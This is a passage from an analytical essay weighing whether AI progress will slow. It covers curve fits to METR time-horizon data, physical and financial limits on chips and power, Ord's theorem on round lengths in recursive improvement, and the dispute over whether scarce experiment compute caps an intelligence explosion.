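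Ge and colleagues also propose a more interesting model, in which AI ability is the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the training that teaches it to reason step by step, each with its own S-curve. They prove that a product of S-curves with staggered turning points can grow rapidly until the last of them levels off. A trend may therefore look smooth only because a new breakthrough arrived each time an old one levelled off. Fitted to METR's data, the two-curve model puts the turning point for basic language models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026, exactly a year after the date from the simple curve. Continued growth would require another breakthrough, and they agree that the data cannot show whether one is coming.

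Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the S-curve first among plateaus that forecasters announced too early, because the next model released rose above it. Second are official forecasts of solar power, which repeatedly predicted that installations would level off, and third are United Nations forecasts that falling birth rates were about to stabilise. A single model above the curve shows that the fitted plateau was a poor basis for forecasting, though it does not prove that growth is exponential.

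METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a more general reason for not fitting a logistic curve. It says that METR has seen no sign of slowing and that, with data from only the left side of an S-curve, small differences can lead to "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

The reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four shapes to METR's more recent data: steady exponential growth, two kinds of accelerating growth and an S-curve. All four fit about equally well. The exponential version reaches a time horizon of one month in September 2028 and one of 125 years in July 2032. The fastest version reaches them in November 2027 and December 2029, while the S-curve almost never reaches either. The reanalysis also tests a model with a literal singularity, but the data barely changed the date assumed at the start, so they are as uninformative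 about a singularity as about a ceiling.

A commenter from METR objected that data going back to 2019 would probably favour exponential or slightly faster growth. The author added the older models and found that the four shapes still fitted about equally well, though all fitted poorly around a visible kink in the trend.

The test also has its own ceiling. In May 2026, along with its result for Claude Mythos Preview, METR added a warning that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A system that can do nearly every task in a test will seem to stop improving even if it doesn't. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those of older models less. The newest points, where a bend would appear, are also the least certain.

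The scale used to measure progress can also change the shape of the curve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A system that improved steadily would move quickly through the easy range and then seem to slow down. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

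Alexander recommends a rule of thumb called Lindy's law for people who know nothing about what drives a trend. Under this rule, a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If the current era of AI began in 2019, the median is seven more years, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22 percent. If the era began with GPT-1, which Alexander dates to 2017, the chance is 18 percent.

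This is a way of admitting ignorance, and Alexander would rather know the cause of a trend than guess its future from its age. The air speed record rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour. Without fitting a curve to the earlier records, a good engineer could have worked out roughly where the last type of engine would reach its limit, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next one.

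## The argument that physical constraints will slow growth soon

Someone who knows what drives a trend can do better than fit a curve to it, and Thorstad tries to do this for machine intelligence. One of his five objections to an intelligence explosion is that fast growth runs into physical constraints. He makes it in under a page, in four steps:

1. One reason fast growth in nature stops is that it meets finite resources and physical laws.
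2. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, is ending for this reason.
3. Any workable way of improving AI will eventually meet similar obstacles, and they will be hard to get around.
4. Growth in machine intelligence will therefore slow, at least while people look for new resources or methods, and perhaps afterwards too.

The first step is true of bacteria in a dish. The third is hard to deny because it is about what happens eventually, and the physical bounds on computation guarantee that much. It therefore supports only a conclusion about the long run. For growth to slow before machines are far above human level, the obstacles have to be close, and the argument's only evidence that they are is Moore's law.

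### The trouble with Moore's law

Thorstad mentions heat, money and the size of transistors. Heat became a problem first. A transistor that switches f times a second at voltage V uses power in proportion to CV²f, where C is the charge it holds per volt. For decades, engineers made each generation of transistors about 30 percent smaller in every direction. This cut C and V to 0.7 of their old values and let f rise by a factor of 1/0.7, so the power per transistor fell to

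0.7 × 0.7² ÷ 0.7 = 0.49.

Chipmakers used to lower the voltage each time they shrank transistors. When a transistor's area fell to 0.49 of its previous value, its power use fell by the same factor, so a square millimetre of chip got no hotter. This stopped working in the mid-2000s, because transistors at even lower voltages leak too much current when they are off. If the voltage stays fixed, the same shrinkage leaves the power per transistor unchanged and doubles the heat per square millimetre.

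Clock speeds have risen little since then, and Thorstad could fairly cite this as a case of physics permanently stopping a fast trend. But designers responded by running many slower processors in parallel, as GPUs do, and that design turned out to suit AI very well.

The money problem looks different now than it did in 2016. Thorstad relies on an article from that year when he says the industry is running out of capital. A leading chip factory costs roughly $20 billion to $30 billion. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs $41 billion, and companies are planning many of them.

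Thorstad says that the best transistors are only ten times as wide as an atom. At most, this is true of their thinnest parts. An H100 has 80 billion transistors on about 8 square centimetres of silicon, so each one has, on average, a square about 100 nanometres across, or more than 400 atoms. The thin parts do cause trouble, since electrons can leak through a barrier a few atoms thick, but there is still room to rearrange or stack everything else.

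These obstacles have made progress harder, but how much they have slowed it depends on the measure. The transistor counts Thorstad cites for 1972 and 2022 amount to 25 doublings in 50 years, exactly the pace of Moore's law. (The 2022 chip joins two pieces of silicon, but counting only one removes just one doubling.) But the Stanford computer scientist John Hennessy (2026) shows in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* that the gaps between chip generations are getting longer. He adds that the industry gave up its shared roadmap ten years ago, after 25 years, because it had become too hard.

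Thorstad has stronger evidence elsewhere in his paper, where he compares research to fishing in a pond: the easy fish are caught first, and each later one takes longer to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s the same amount led to less than one. Chip research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, according to an economic review he cites, and Moore's law continued only because the industry put far more people and money into it.

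The chip figures can also support the other side. An 18-fold increase in research effort is about four doublings. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of transistors. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, progress speeds up if this ratio is above 1 and the technology does its own research. The comparison is rough, because chips also depend on factories and machine tools that take years to build, but it shows that research can become much less productive and still produce large gains.

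### An obstacle is not yet a slowdown

AI has not depended on Moore's law. A doubling every two years is growth of 41 percent a year, but the total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown by about 230 percent a year since 2022, according to an Epoch AI estimate from January 2026. Companies managed this by buying more chips and by designing them specially for AI. These changes more than made up for the weakening of Moore's law, so Thorstad's main example does not support his conclusion very well.

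On a more charitable reading, Thorstad is trying to put the burden of proof on people who predict an explosion. He says that his reasons for scepticism do not imply that one is impossible. An extraordinary claim, in his sense, is one with a low probability before anyone looks at the evidence. If that probability is 1 percent, the evidence has to be 99 times as likely in a world with an explosion as in one without it just to make the odds even, and a few suggestive considerations are not strong enough evidence to do that.

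He also chose near-term constraints. Overheating chips, expensive factories and the need to mine materials and generate power are problems for this decade, and he points out that they take time to solve even when a solution exists. This makes his argument much better than the crude argument that Landauer's bound will limit next year's AI.

The burden of proof is a good reason not to believe in hyperbolic growth through many orders of magnitude without strong evidence. But it doesn't justify expecting a slowdown by any particular date, since that is also a forecast and needs its own support. Someone who finds both cases weak should be unsure whether growth will slow soon.

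### The day the population was meant to be infinite

Thorstad also uses von Foerster's forecast that the world's population would reach infinity on 13 November 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive on that date.

The case is useful because the growth slowed so early. The formula requires the yearly growth rate to keep rising, from 1.9 percent in 1975 to 3.7 percent in 2000 and more than 50 percent by 2025. The real rate peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s, fell below the formula's rate in about 1975 and is now under 1 percent. The population stayed near the formula's curve until the 1990s, but only because it had been above it, so anyone who looked only at the total would have missed the slowdown for about twenty years.

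The human population was far below the limit set by sunlight when its growth slowed. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy, and about 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth's surface. If plants turned 1 percent of that into food, they could feed ten trillion people, more than a thousand times the present number. Such a population might be impossible for other reasons, but not for lack of sunlight. Growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, starting in rich countries, where food was most plentiful.

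Thorstad says that projecting population growth forwards was a "Malthusian mistake", but Malthus's own mistake was to expect food shortages to stop that growth. In the United Nations projection Thorstad quotes, the population levels off at around 11 billion by 2100. In a more recent one, it peaks at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

The case supports Thorstad's general scepticism more than it supports his argument from physical constraints, because no nearby limit was involved. For AI, the closest equivalent to falling birth rates would be investors deciding to stop paying.

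### Chips and power in 2026

Growth in AI hardware has slowed from its peak but remains very fast. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. Signs of further slowing are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

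Those figures are for new chips. Total capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the latest year that Epoch AI's *AI chips* page covers. If 2.6 replaces the factors for hardware prices and spending in DeepMind's estimate, effective compute grows by a factor of 7.8 a year instead of 11.25. At that rate, effective compute would take nearly seven years to grow by six orders of magnitude, rather than just under six.

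Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its page on *AI data centers* says that the record for power has doubled every ten months. Together, these rates imply that computing per watt doubles about every 23 months, since 1/7 − 1/10 = 1/23.3. On a logarithmic scale, about 70 percent of the growth in capacity therefore comes from using more electricity and 30 percent from better equipment. These figures are approximate because the records began at slightly different times and often belonged to different sites. If the supply of power stopped growing, growth in the capacity of the largest data centres would fall from about 230 percent a year to about 43 percent.

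Forecasters disagree about whether that could happen soon. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres, expects companies to add more than 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2027 alone. It is less sure about 2028, and considers a long freeze on permits in Texas the biggest risk to construction in the United States. The property company JLL is more cautious, forecasting that global data-centre capacity will grow from 103 gigawatts to 200 by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten* (2026). If SemiAnalysis is right about 2027, that year will add at least half the increase JLL expects by 2030.

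Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate is higher still, at 183 gigawatts in the United States by 2032. By his conversion, that is as much electricity as 155 million average American households use, which is more households than the country has. This would be an enormous load for the grid, but it is small compared with the sunlight available. Texas gets about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night. Solar panels that captured a fifth of it would need to cover 4,600 square kilometres, less than 1 percent of the state, to supply 183 gigawatts. They would also need storage and wires.

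Power is also a small part of the cost. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion, including $5.6 billion for computers, $2.2 billion for the buildings and $0.4 billion for additional power infrastructure. If the power infrastructure cost five times as much, the campus would cost about 20 percent more. Companies would pay that, but they can't easily pay to get a grid connection or a permit sooner.

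### How much money is left

Finance could slow growth sooner than any of these. Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet increased their combined capital spending from $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh expects more than $800 billion in 2026. For the first time, that is more than the five companies earn from their operations. They are making up the difference with leases, joint ventures and debt.

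Their willingness to borrow is reasonable while customers want more than the industry can supply. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla (2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI had concluded in August from a study of Anthropic's plans that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

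The supply of investment may well limit AI growth soon. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks was 1.4 percent of American GDP in early 2026. All private investment in the United States, including every new house, factory and lorry, is about 18 percent. Spending on AI could therefore grow about 13-fold before it equalled all private investment. That is just over one order of magnitude, compared with the 23 that Forethought's estimates give for improvements on Earth. If spending kept growing at DeepMind's estimate of 2.5 times a year, it would reach that level in less than three years. Its growth would have to slow before then, unless foreign money filled the gap or AI made the economy much larger.

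Even optimistic forecasts imply that investment will grow much more slowly than in the last few years. Van Nieuwerburgh expects total investment of $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year. He calculates that this would be a bigger share of the economy than America's booms in canals, railways, electrification, motorways or telecommunications. Yet that average allows only about two more doublings of the present share by 2032, whereas growth of 2.5 times a year would mean eight.

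This is a better argument for an early slowdown in hardware than the one from Moore's law. The new debts depend on uncertain demand from a few tenants and on chips that may soon be obsolete. If AI disappointed investors for a year or two, they could cut off the money and so slow AI further, a feedback that physical limits lack.

### Dettmers and Fu on the end of better chips

If spending has to slow, chip quality matters more, and some experts think it has nearly stopped improving. One is Tim Dettmers, known for getting AI models to run on very low-precision numbers. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he complained that people who discuss superintelligence treat computing as abstract when it is a physical process.

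Dettmers starts with the movement of data. A chip has to bring numbers together before it can combine them, and he says the resources this takes rise with the square of the distance. Processors keep data in several small memories called caches. These all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because they are farther away. Shrinking transistors has made arithmetic take so few resources that memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. Dettmers says it would be easy to build a chip that did 10^19 operations per second, but it would be useless because nothing could supply it with data quickly enough.

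By his account, GPUs stopped improving in performance per dollar in about 2018, and later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as special circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory beside the processor, and shorter numbers. Cutting numbers from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, for example, leaves only two more halvings before each number is a single bit. He expected improvements in how racks of chips work together to run out in 2026 or 2027. Making models bigger would then become too expensive, so he expected one or two more years of progress from scale.

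Dettmers concludes that a superintelligence could not set off runaway growth, because chips and neural networks would already be close to the best that physics allows. He compares this to the human brain, which he thinks cannot get any larger because a pregnant woman could not eat enough to fuel larger brains for both herself and her baby. This limit comes from how much a mother can eat, so it does not apply to intelligence in general. A 200-megawatt data centre, for example, uses ten million times as much power as a brain.

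Dan Fu, who leads the team that writes low-level GPU programs at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu accepts that the constraints are real but thinks the industry wastes most of the hardware it already has. Leading training runs often use only about 20 percent of their chips' top speed, and running a finished model often uses less than 10 percent. He also points out that the models of 2025 were trained on old hardware, and that clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs had yet to make a difference.

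Fu expects another tenfold gain from designing software and hardware together. Raising training from 20 percent of top speed to 100 percent would make it five times as fast, and switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers would double that, which only just reaches a factor of ten. But no real training run gets to 100 percent. Even a tenfold gain equals less than a year and a half of growth, since the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI.

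Fu and Dettmers are largely describing the same fact. Chips run at 20 percent of their top speed mostly because data reaches them too slowly, which is the problem Dettmers starts from. Fu believes better engineering can shorten this delay, but Dettmers thinks most of that engineering is already done.

The evidence from 2026 favours Fu so far. Epoch AI's Jason Li has built an index that rates chips on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much as its raw computing power. The bottleneck that worried Dettmers has eased faster than arithmetic has improved. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra on a cluster of the kind Fu had in mind. Dettmers had suspected a plateau in model quality, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The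 Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's general index of ability in November, scoring above the trend for the reasoning models that came before Astra.

This doesn't refute his forecast for hardware. He allowed for further gains in 2026 and perhaps 2027, and several of the recent ones may be the one-off kind he described. The main test of his forecast will come after that. His doubts are also about runaway growth, not AI's usefulness. By January 2026, when he debated Fu in *The End of GPU Scaling?*, he was telling people to use AI agents or be left behind.

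### Law, engineering or economics

These constraints differ in how close we are to reaching them and in what it would take to remove them, though people call them all physical because chips and power stations are physical things.

| Constraint | Kind | How near |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum heat from erasing a bit | Physical law | Six or more orders of magnitude away |
| Heat from switching silicon transistors | Engineering | About two orders of magnitude away |
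| Size of transistors | Physical law, for present designs | Already making new generations slower to arrive |
| Bits per number | Logic | Two halvings left, from 4 bits to 1 |
| Moving data | Engineering, and in the end the speed of light | Already leaves most chips partly idle |
| Cost of chip factories | Economics | High, but buyers are paying |
| Power and grid connections | Engineering and politics | Delays now, possibly serious from 2028 |
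| Investment | Economics | About one order of magnitude away |

People could relax most of the nearest constraints by spending more, changing a rule or designing something different. The constraint in the first row, which nobody could ever remove for an ordinary computer, is the farthest away. Two rows are harder to classify. No amount of spending can make the thinnest part of a transistor thinner than an atom, but another kind of switch might not need to be so thin. Moving data will always take time, but the amount of data that must move depends on the design of the chip and the program.

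Physical limits are therefore weaker evidence for an early slowdown than defenders of the argument suggest. The table supports a forecast that hardware will grow more slowly around 2030 than it does today, mainly because growth in spending will slow. Silicon could still become about 200 times as efficient as an H100, but at the usual pace of improvement that would take almost two decades, which is too slow to replace the growth that now comes from spending.

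### Better software on the same chips

Every row of the table is a limit on hardware, but effective compute also grows when software improves, and Thorstad's argument about heat, factories and atoms does not apply to that growth. If hardware stopped improving tomorrow and nobody bought another chip, more efficient algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 3 every year, according to the DeepMind estimate. Effective compute would then take about 2.2 times as long to grow by the same factor.

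There is good evidence for such gains. According to the same Epoch AI figures, the cost of getting a fixed level of performance from a language model has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Elliot Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that AI prices are falling faster than those of any other transformative technology in history. Computing per dollar improves by a factor of only about 1.5 a year, so even at the low end, hardware leaves a factor of about 6 unexplained. Most of that probably comes from software, though some may come from lower profit margins.

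These figures measure how quickly existing abilities get cheaper, which may differ from how quickly new ones appear. A company that can run last year's model for a ninth of the price can run nine times as many copies for the same money, but the copies won't necessarily be able to do anything new. Still, if they can do AI research, the company has nine times as many AI researchers, which is the kind of growth that matters for an intelligence explosion. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, described above, the supply of chips is fixed, and there is still a better-than-even chance of three years' progress in one.

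Dettmers disagrees because he thinks the transformer, the design behind almost all language models, is already near its physical optimum. He expects only small gains from changing how it handles information. He may be right about the design, but much recent progress has come from what developers do with a transformer, such as training it to reason step by step. His argument is about moving data around a chip, so it provides little evidence about how good that training can get.

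Thorstad's more general answer is that the easy ideas eventually run out, even if machines are doing the research. He notes that computer scientists have been working on search algorithms and neural networks for a very long time. This is a serious objection to growth through many orders of magnitude, but he concedes that it may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump" beyond what people know now. No one knows how large a jump it takes to get far above human level, and events in 2026 have counted against the view that few ideas remain.

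A fixed supply of chips might also limit how fast AI software improves, because researchers often have to train a model to test an idea.

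## How short a round of improvement can be

Before a new idea can speed up AI research, researchers have to test it and build it into a system that helps find the next idea. AI therefore improves in rounds, and every round takes time. Ord calls the time from one system to its improved successor the generation time. The equations for hyperbolic growth leave out this delay, so in them every small gain feeds back instantly.

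Ord compares an intelligence explosion to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the howl grows in steps of that length. These steps are too short to notice, so the growth seems smooth. Rounds of AI research can last months or years, and steps that long make a big difference.

Suppose each round adds the square of the system's current level. At one round a month, a system that starts at 1 goes to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five months, 3,263,442. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², where A is the level and t is time in months, reaches infinity after one month. The version with rounds never does, because only finitely many rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

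### Ord's theorem

Rounds can still produce a literal singularity if they keep getting shorter. Let T_n be the generation time of round n, and ΔA_n the amount that the round adds to A. Ord proves that A has a literal singularity if and only if both of these are true:

1. The times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … have a finite total.
2. The gains ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … eventually add up to more than any finite number.

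The proof covers three cases. If the times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so A is still finite then. If the gains have a finite total, A stays finite even after infinitely many rounds. If the times have a finite total but the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by a finite date, and A passes every finite level before then.

Solomonoff's halving series passes both tests, since its rounds take only four years in all and each one doubles the speed of computers.

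If rounds shorten too slowly, there is no singularity, however large the gain from each round. Suppose round n takes 1/n years. These times form the harmonic series, which has no finite total, so infinitely many rounds cannot fit into a finite time. Ord points out that this is true even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A would then have more than 600 digits after four rounds, or about two years.

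Now suppose round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is very slightly shorter, and adds 1/n to A. The rounds take about 101 years in total and the gains have no limit, so this is a literal singularity. But a year and a half before the singularity, A is still only a little over 400. We can therefore infer very little from whether growth ever becomes infinite about how fast it is at any time that matters.

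### What a shortest round does to growth

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. If they can't, the first condition fails and there is no literal singularity. A then approaches linear growth if each round adds the same amount, or exponential growth if each round adds the same percentage.

If no round can take less than a month, a system in which A starts at 1 and gains 1 per round would need at least 83,000 years or so to reach a million. A system that doubles A in each round can grow by a factor of 2^12 = 4,096 a year and reach a million in 20 months, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. If A is effective compute, that yearly growth factor is hundreds of times DeepMind's estimate for recent years, which was about tenfold.

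A minimum generation time rules out infinite capability in a finite time, but it limits the pace of improvement only if something also limits the gain per round. A system restricted to monthly rounds could still add the square of its current capability in each one, and its gains would grow without limit.

Ord considers steady percentage gains quite plausible, and describes how an intelligence explosion might then unfold in four phases, which he numbers from 0:

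- **Phase 0.** People do all the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
- **Phase 1.** AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate climbs.
- **Phase 2.** The rounds are as short as they can get. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
- **Phase 3.** A nears its ceiling and levels off.

In a made-up example, people carry out the first round, which takes 12 months and doubles A from 1 to 2. The next three rounds take 6, 3 and 1½ months and each double A again, so it reaches 16 after 22½ months. Every later round takes one month, so A is only 32 at month 24, when it would have become infinite if the rounds had kept halving in length. A passes a million 16 months after the end of phase 1, unless a ceiling has already begun to slow it.

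Anyone watching during phase 1 would see growth accelerate and might well predict a singularity at month 24. Ord warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity. If a measure of AI grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, many people would call that hyperbolic. If the pattern continued indefinitely, the measure would grow by a factor of roughly e^(0.05t²) after t months, which is more than 1,300 in the first year but never reaches infinity.

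### How long training takes

According to Ord, the loops by which AI could improve AI take anything from seconds to decades. In the quickest, an AI rewrites its scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools and instructions. This affects only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Designing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on chips, is at the slow end.

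Training a new model falls in between. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, say that training runs can now take three months or more. They calculate that full automation would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half, if the returns to research stayed at the levels seen in recent data and nothing else slowed progress. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. To keep up that pace if training still took three months, each new model would have to improve on the last by as much as models now improve in two and a half years.

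Developers can get around this by continuing to improve the same model after its main training, which they already do, or by using better algorithms to train a new model faster. If software became a thousand times more efficient, a run that now takes three months could produce an equally good model in about two hours. But an efficiency gain used to shorten training can't also be used to improve the model. This trade-off made almost no difference in Forethought's simulation. Chan and colleagues are less sure, because there is no direct evidence of how far either method can go.

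The three-month length of a training run is also partly a choice. A company with a fixed number of chips gets a better model by running them for longer, and it loses little by waiting while progress is slow. If a month's delay meant falling far behind a rival, the company would probably choose shorter runs.

### Signals inside a training cluster

A company can also shorten a run by using more chips, but only up to a point. Training is a long series of small updates to the model, each of which starts from the result of the last. Within an update, the data must pass through the model's layers in order and then back again. Many chips can share the work on one layer, but they must exchange results before the next layer can start.

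These exchanges take a few microseconds each, and they add up. If a model has 100 layers and each one adds a delay of 10 microseconds in each direction, every update takes at least 2 milliseconds. The company can then make at most about four billion updates in three months, however many chips it buys.

In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) modelled how large a three-month training run could get. With the usual hardware of 2024, chips would spend more and more time waiting for data once a run exceeded about 10^28 operations. Specialised high-speed links, which already existed, would raise this threshold to about 10^30. At about 10^31, the delays alone would fill the three months. At the growth rates of the time, training runs would reach 10^28 operations in about 2027 and 10^31 in about 2031.

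The first of those dates looks early, since training GPT-6 Astra took about 8 × 10^26 operations by the estimate above. Epoch AI forecasts between 10^28 and 3 × 10^29 operations for the largest sites in 2030, a range that would require the faster links.

For the length of a round, the more important question is how large a run could be if it had to finish sooner. A rough answer follows from how the parts of a training run grow with its total compute, C:

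- The amount of data grows as C^(1/2), if developers enlarge the model and its data together.
- The amount of data that each update can usefully handle grows as about C^(1/6), which is Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's prediction from theory. The number of updates therefore grows as C^(1/3).
- The number of layers grows as C^(1/6), if the model gets deeper and wider in proportion.

The number of steps that must happen one after another is the number of updates times the number of layers, and it grows as C^(1/2). The largest possible run is therefore proportional to the square of the time available. Cutting the time from three months to one lowers the limit of 10^31 by a factor of nine, to about 10^30, which is still more than a thousand times the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. Cutting it to one day lowers the limit to about 10^27.

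Signal delays would hardly affect monthly rounds, but they would limit daily rounds to models of about the present size. A shortage of chips would limit a company long before the delays did, because a run of 10^27 operations in a day would need more than ten million Grace Blackwell GPUs.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think better links between chips could raise the limits by at most two orders of magnitude. After that, developers would need models with fewer, wider layers, or training methods that use more data effectively in each update. They warn that both may be difficult, but neither would break a law of physics. The speed of light sets a minimum delay between two chips, but the algorithm determines how many times signals have to travel between them.

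### Chips and factories

Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use improved software in its own research almost immediately, whereas new hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. If each round of hardware improvement takes two years, even a tenfold gain per round amounts to only 3.2-fold growth a year. That is not far above the recent growth of the world's chip supply, so AI could design far better chips without causing an explosion through hardware alone, unless it also found a way to build factories much faster.

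For this reason, most recent work on fast growth assumes chips stay the same and only the software improves. But researchers also need chips to test better software.

### A cap of 32

Suppose that a company suddenly has a million AI researchers but no more chips for their experiments. They will have plenty of ideas and a very long queue to try them out. Economists describe situations like this with a formula in which the pace of research, R, depends on labour, L, and compute for experiments, C:

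R = [½L^ρ + ½C^ρ]^(1/ρ).

All three equal 1 at today's level, and the two halves give labour and compute equal weight. The substitution parameter, ρ, measures how well one can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. Below zero they are complements, so a shortage of one holds back research however much there is of the other.

With compute fixed at 1 and ρ at −0.2, the formula becomes

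R = [½L^(−0.2) + ½]^(−5).

As L increases, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero. What remains is (½)^(−5), or 32. Unlimited AI researchers could therefore make progress at most 32 times as fast, and most of the increase needs a huge number of them:

| Research labour | Pace of progress |
|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.8 times today's |
| 1,000 times | 10 times |
| 1 million times | 24 times |
| Unlimited | 32 times |

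Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. These companies now employ thousands. By this formula, a thousandfold increase would make progress about ten times as fast, close to the eightfold median Forethought uses for the first jump in speed.

However, the AI researchers need chips to run on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) counts this as a separate use of compute, alongside experiments and training new models, and a company with a fixed supply has to divide it among these uses. The paper also lists human labour and data as possible bottlenecks.

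The number 32 depends heavily on the assumptions. With equal weights, the cap is 2^(1/|ρ|), which is 1,024 if ρ is −0.1 and only 4 if ρ is −0.5. If ρ is zero or higher, there is no cap. Keeping ρ at −0.2 but lowering the weight on compute from 50 percent to 40 raises the cap to 98. Nobody knows any of these numbers well enough to say whether the true cap is nearer 4 or 1,000.

### The dispute over experiments

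Forethought's simulation assumes that ρ is zero, so it has no cap. Davidson and Houlden call this an important assumption and defend their estimate of the speed-up with several kinds of evidence.

One strong objection to the low cap of 32 comes from AI researchers' own estimates. AI 2027 asked them how much slower progress would be with a tenth of their compute, and they said about 40 percent. The formula above predicts 72 percent. With ρ still at −0.2, matching their answer requires giving compute a weight of only 18 percent, which raises the cap to about 4,800. However, this uses guesses about a tenfold cut to estimate the effect of a change many times larger.

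In another survey, five researchers directly estimated how much the AI workforce in Forethought's simulation would speed up AI progress. That workforce supplies 900 times as much research labour as the people it replaces. Their estimates ranged from 2 to 20 times, with an average of 5. When they estimated the sources of the speed-up one at a time, the average was 14. Five people is a very small sample, and the large difference between the two averages suggests that they weren't sure.

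Davidson and Houlden also mention a thought experiment in which the leading companies have 30 times fewer researchers, who each think 30 times more slowly. Someone who expects progress to collapse in that case should perhaps expect the opposite change to speed it up a great deal. This argument is weaker than it looks, because researchers can be essential today even if adding more of them would not be very useful. By the formula with the cap of 32, cutting labour 900-fold makes progress 88 times slower, while raising it 900-fold makes progress only 10 times faster.

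Their best argument is that better researchers would get more out of the same chips. They could test ideas on smaller models, choose experiments more carefully and notice sooner when one is going wrong. In the formula, this raises C as well as L, and the cap is 32 times C. If AI researchers needed only a tenth of the compute to learn as much from an experiment as people do, the cap would be 320. More efficient software has the same effect, because it lets the same chips run more experiments.

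That argument fails if experiments have to keep up with the largest models. A trick that works on a small model may do nothing for one a thousand times larger, and if the tests have to grow in proportion, better software doesn't make more of them possible. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They found that compute and labour were substitutes when they counted all research compute alike, which would mean no cap, but complements when they allowed for the growing size of the leading models.

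So the answer changes with the assumption that the data was supposed to test. The sample is also small, and none of the four companies has had a thousand times as many researchers on the same chips. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, call the evidence mixed. They note that researchers can predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that more research might improve these predictions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models when AI labour can replace human labour, leaves the compute for experiments to future research.

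Erdil, who co-wrote the study of signal delays, and Matthew Barnett are on the other side of this dispute. They doubt that a software explosion could last for more than one order of magnitude. A shortage of compute for experiments would be one reason to share their doubt, but only if it were much more severe than a cap of 32.

Forethought's median numbers imply that if research effort stops growing, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 19 percent longer than the one before, because ideas get harder to find. If unlimited AI labour made progress 32 times as fast from the first day, the pace would fall back to today's after 20 doublings. Those doublings would take about 15 months and make software a million times more efficient. For the pace to fall back after a tenfold gain, unlimited AI labour would have to make progress only about 1.8 times as fast at the start.

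Erdil and Barnett could still be right if ideas run out much faster than Forethought assumes. But a fixed supply of chips doesn't by itself make a software explosion small unless labour is of very little use without more chips.

### Which research tasks AI can do

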